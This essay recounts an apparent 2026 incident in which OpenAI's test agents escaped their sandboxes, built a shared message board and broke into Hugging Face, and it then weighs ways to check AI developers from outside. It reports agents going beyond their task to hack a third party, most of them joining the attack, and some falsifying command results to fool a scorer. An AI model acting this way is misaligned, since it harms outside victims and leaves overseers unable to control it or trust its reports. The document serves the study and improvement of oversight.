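| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the store. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
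| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |
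| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of these ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public also uses.

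#### Why several safeguards failed together

The sandboxes failed because every agent got its software from the same store. The store gave agents a route to the internet and a place to leave messages, so a weakness in this one component broke their isolation from both the internet and each other. Many agents also shared a password for the store until early July. OpenAI removed that password when it rebuilt the store, but within two days agents had found other ways to misuse it.

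The alarms worked better than the response to them. Staff knew about the improvised message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp its importance even after the outage in July. Another alarm would probably have helped little at that point. OpenAI needed a rule to stop the test after such an alarm until someone understood it.

The agents' instructions were a further safeguard, because they limited each agent to using one particular flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% joined in. If 533 human employees had been invited to join a theft, more would surely have refused, and somebody would have told a manager. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on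 the forum LessWrong, proposes honouring an agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

Many of the agents also had the same reason to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some tasks could not be solved in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which is useful in an office assistant but made the problem worse here.

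#### Finding out who did it

OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then Hugging Face had cut off their access. The alarm of 19 July concerned different activity, on OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, so the discovery was partly luck. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords because of the break-in. The companies solved the case by comparing their separate records.

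The agents' own records were less dependable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent had made the recorded result of a command differ from what had really happened. These trials were small and obvious, and seemed meant to deceive an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different records.

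The investigators said they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to spell out that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They found no instance of it lying but could not rule that out.

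#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has narrowed its research systems' access to the internet and now puts risky code behind two separate layers of network controls. It has extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

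The presumption in favour of pausing is probably the most valuable change, because it addresses the decision that went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made that assessment knowing what the agents had done, and the next group of agents may act differently. The monitor also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend.

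### Who checks the developer

Wijk and colleagues could not say whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because their agreement with the company excluded that question. An outside check is most useful when the checker is independent of the company, can see the relevant information and can stop something. Existing schemes and proposals differ on all three points.

#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with continuing access to its staff and records. American bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks in a similar way. Wijk and colleagues did something like embedded evaluation at OpenAI for six days, over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no power to stop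 anything.

Even so, they learned things that a reader of OpenAI's report would miss. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could fool it. The repeat visits mattered too. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, pointed out what was missing and eventually received about 1,300. An evaluator who is there every week has more chances to notice such gaps.

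The obvious danger is capture, in which a checker comes to serve the organisation it checks. METR took no fee for the investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 of computing credits for the work. The investigators admit that they needed good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage future invitations, and that this influenced judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Another LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and wanted a law to compel this if companies refuse. The investigators' worry about invitations is reasonable while access is voluntary, but it is also a good argument for such a law.

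#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking;
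- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

This arrangement resembles a division of powers, but every part is inside the company or answers to it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. The published terms don't specify what the auditor may see, and they don't give it the power to halt a release. The board committee could presumably order a halt, but its members also have duties to shareholders.

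The signatories have since agreed, on 3 December, to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. Four weeks is little time to find an auditor with the right skills, let alone negotiate its access, so the contracts will be more informative than the announcement.

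The government also reviews advanced models under a separate voluntary scheme based on a June 2026 executive order. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objects that the framework for these reviews is confidential and asks the president to publish it. Some parts of a review, such as instructions for an attack, may have to stay secret, but outsiders cannot judge the reviews without seeing the rules.

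#### Audit laws and a register of auditors

An audit law such as Illinois's makes audits a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise. This matters most for a developer that would never have volunteered, or that would drop its auditor after a bad report. But a legal requirement alone does not make auditors independent, because they have a reason to be lenient if the developer still chooses and pays them.

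A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed rate, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI developer's controls, so rechecking would be harder for AI, but random assignment and central payment would work in the same way.

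California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a public register in which AI auditors enrol before they carry out audits that state law requires, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register helps customers find out who audited a system and gives auditors a reputation to protect. It does not determine which auditor a company gets or give the auditor any power over whether a system is released. Its usefulness also depends on the laws that require audits.

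#### Safety cases

A regulator can require a developer to show that its system is safe enough for a particular use, instead of asking an auditor to look for problems. The developer does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator writes the case and may not operate the installation unless the regulator accepts it, so the regulator can stop the work without having to prove that it is unsafe.

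To make a safety case for its hacking tests, OpenAI would have had to claim, with evidence, that agents could not reach the internet or one another. By 7 July the company had found agents doing both. A reviewer could have asked how the rebuilt store prevented this, and OpenAI could have waited for the answer before running the tests.

The developer also decides what goes into the argument, so a safety case can end up confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. An outside adviser had signed it off. Reviewers therefore need to be free to run tests the developer did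 not choose.

| Check | Who appoints the checker | What it may see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues' investigation | OpenAI invited them | Transcripts and messages from dates OpenAI set | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | Whatever the agreement allows | Nothing, unless the agreement adds a veto |
| White House accord | Each company | Not specified in the published terms | Nothing directly |
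| Audit law | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | The records the law opens | Nothing, unless an official acts on the report |
| Auditor register | The developer chooses among registered auditors | Whatever other laws allow | Nothing |
| Safety case on the offshore model | The state | The developer's argument and evidence | The activity itself |

#### Cost and speed

Outside checks cost money and expose trade secrets, and a rule that suits OpenAI could ruin a small firm. Legislators can address most of these problems by applying the rule only to developers above a certain size, and evaluators can read sensitive material on the developer's premises, as METR's evaluators did. The computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation are a small sum for a company that trains the most capable models. A shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome, because those who understand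 these models best often work for the developers.

The objection about speed is more serious. An annual audit would not have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. METR suggests a narrower initial investigation to establish the basic facts quickly.

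An auditor can also test in advance whether a company would react fast enough. It could set off a realistic false alarm at three in the morning, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to stop the test.
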